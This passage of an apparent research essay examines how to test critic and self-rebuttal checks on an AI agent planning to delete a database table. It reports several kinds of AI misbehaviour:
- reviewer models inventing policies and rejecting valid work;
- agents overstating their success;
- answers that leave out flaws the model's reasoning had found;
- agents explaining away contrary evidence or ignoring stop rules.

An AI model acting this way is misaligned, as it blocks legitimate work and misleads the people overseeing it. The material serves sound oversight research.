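GPT-4.1 looks better than Claude Haiku 5.5 if only misses are counted, but it rejected more than half of the working modules. Reviewers often invented requirements that were not in the specification. A critic of the database plan might similarly claim that company policy requires two signatures for a deletion when there is no such policy.

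Planted flaws can make a critic look better than it is. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both real and artificial bugs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. An artificial bug usually changes one visible detail, whereas a real one is in model-written code that looks right. This is another reason to test a check on the agent's own mistakes.

Critics also find it harder to notice what is missing than what is wrong in the text. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested an auditor on flawed evaluations of climate policies. The auditor caught 86% to 91% of the flaws in the text but only 45% of omissions. The agent's plan omits the yearly use of invoices_old, so a test made up of false statements would overestimate the chance of catching the problem. When the auditor missed an omission, it usually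 answered "unknown" rather than approving the evaluation. A self-rebuttal check that blocks undecided cases would still stop the deletion.

A critic can also reject a bad plan for the wrong reason. In Mahmud's study, Llama flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the bug in only 41% of them. If the agent then fixes the wrong problem, its new plan may be just as harmful, so evaluators should grade the critic's reason as well as its verdict.

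Mahmud found that three of the weaker reviewers became 8 percentage points more accurate on average when they wrote their reasons before the verdict rather than after it. Telling them to trace the logic step by step did not help if they still gave the verdict first. A judge in a self-rebuttal check should therefore write "delete" or "do not delete" last.

### Whether the criticism improves anything

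A critique can reach the right verdict and still be poor. For *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people grade critiques from an earlier benchmark, which counted a critique as good if it correctly said whether a solution was right. Almost a third of the critiques that passed this test were of low quality. *RealCritic* instead scores a critique by whether the corrected solution that follows it is right.

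This method has a loophole, because a model may ignore the critique and solve the problem again from scratch. Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions to discourage this and checked for it afterwards. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, which gives credit only if the critique identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on it, and that weakness improves. Suppose a critic warns that deleting invoices_old will slow the server, and the agent also decides to copy the table while rewriting its plan. The critic gets no credit for the copy, even though it saves the company's records, because the warning was about server speed.

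The test should also score what the judge reads, because a model can identify a problem in its reasoning and leave it out of its answer. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models question faulty premises in requests for recommendations. In 27% of the cases where the reasoning had identified a faulty premise, the answer didn't mention it. If a critic's reasoning mentions the auditors but its objection doesn't, the objection does nothing to protect the table.

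### Scoring stated risks

If the agent or critic states the probability that a plan will do harm, a company can later compare these numbers with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An agent that puts the risk of harm at 5% scores 0.0025 if the deletion is harmless and 0.9025 if it is harmful. Confident mistakes therefore raise the score sharply.

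A better Brier score doesn't always mean better judgement. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished programming tasks an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% of them succeeded. A forecaster who said 35% every time would get a better (lower) score than one who said 73% every time, 0.23 compared with 0.37, but neither would be able to tell a good solution from a bad one.

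The bug search lowered GPT's confidence on good and bad work alike. It reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates from 0.42 to 0.30, but mathematically rescaling the original estimates reduced it to 0.01. A test of self-rebuttal should therefore report AUROC alongside the Brier score, to show whether objections help the agent tell harmful plans from good ones.

### Deciding in advance what would stop the action

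An agent that plans to delete the table invoices_old may find a yearly job that reads it, then explain the job away as obsolete. One way to prevent this is to write down, before searching for evidence, which findings would stop the deletion. The list might include any job that reads the table, any employee who says they need it, and a failed test of the backup.

The evidence that such commitments work is preliminary. Hu asked a small Qwen model to state what would justify changing its answer, then showed it other models' answers. A judge from the same model family flagged about 37% of 76 harmful changes as breaking the model's own commitment. The commitment did not prevent those changes, but it revealed something that the model's later explanations had not. One wording of the request also increased the rate of answer changes from 31% to 40%. Hu ran the experiment once and calls for people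 to check the judge's verdicts. The result includes no figure for helpful changes, so it is unclear whether harmful changes break commitments more often than helpful ones.

A larger experiment suggests that a commitment needs to be enforced. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. They recorded judgements from some of the agents, which called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time when the tool failed. Most of these agents kept searching, though they could sometimes have answered from memory. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped searching and answered on only 1 of 292 questions.

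The researchers then added a rule to the prompt telling agents to answer after five consecutive useless results. Of four open-weight models, two partly followed the rule and two did not. Reminding agents how many useless results they had received did not make them use that number to decide when to stop. When the software enforced the rule by leaving "answer" as the only option, every model succeeded more often with a failing tool. The result also held on 300 new questions. These agents were deciding when to stop searching, and an agent might take a commitment about deleting data more seriously. Still, it is safer for software to cancel the deletion when it finds a job that reads invoices_old than to trust the agent to remember its promise.

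A commitment covers only the evidence its writer expected. "Stop if a monthly report reads the table" would miss the auditors. "Stop if anything reads the table" would catch them, but a backup program that reads every table might then block the deletion. Open objections are still useful for dangers nobody listed.

The company can also commit in advance to a standard that a self-rebuttal check must meet before it can block actions. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a team that did this for its automated monitor. The company could first run the check without letting it stop anything, and turn on blocking only if misses and false alarms stay below preset limits. Without such a rule, a company that has spent months building the check may find reasons to turn on blocking whatever the results.

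### A test of the whole check

To find out whether self-rebuttal itself helps, a company has to compare it with more than an unchecked agent. Any pause gives the agent a second chance, and even random flags improved the results of one agent in the JevAct tests. The company could put the same plans through four conditions:

| Condition | Text added before the decision | What the comparison measures |
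|---|---|---|
| No check | None | – |
| Placebo | Neutral text of the same length as the objections and answers | Compared with no check: the effect of a pause, more text and a judge |
| Self-rebuttal | The agent's objections and its answers | Compared with placebo: the effect of arguing against the plan |
| Separate critic | A fresh copy's objections and the agent's answers | Compared with self-rebuttal: the effect of separating the critic |

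In the last three conditions, the agent may revise or withdraw its plan, and the same judge then approves or refuses the plan. The agent and the critic need access to the same records. If only the separate critic could search the scheduled jobs, it might do better because of the search rather than because it was separate.

Chen and Chen used this kind of placebo in their household game, and neutral text of equal length changed the accuracy of single decisions by at most 1.1 percentage points. A company could also adapt their test of mismatched predictions by adding a condition in which the judge reads objections to a different plan. If these stopped as many harmful deletions as the real objections did, something other than the content of the objections would be protecting the data.

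The plans should come in pairs, like Mahmud's modules. The agent would receive the same request on two copies of the database, one with the yearly job and one without, and the company would keep the cases in which the agent planned to delete invoices_old both times. The company would then run each plan through all four conditions and check the resulting database, so nobody would have to rate how convincing the arguments were. A deletion that breaks the yearly report counts as a miss, and a refusal to delete an unused table counts as a false alarm.

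The company should choose the number of plans and the main comparison before the test starts. If the placebo stopped 20% of harmful plans and self-rebuttal stopped 40%, the test would need roughly 80 harmful plans in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an improvement from 30% to 40% would take about 360. Using the same plans in every condition may reduce these numbers somewhat. If 5% of an agent's ordinary plans are harmful, finding 80 harmful ones would take about 1,600 plans, so the company would probably have to set up situations where the agent is likely to make mistakes.
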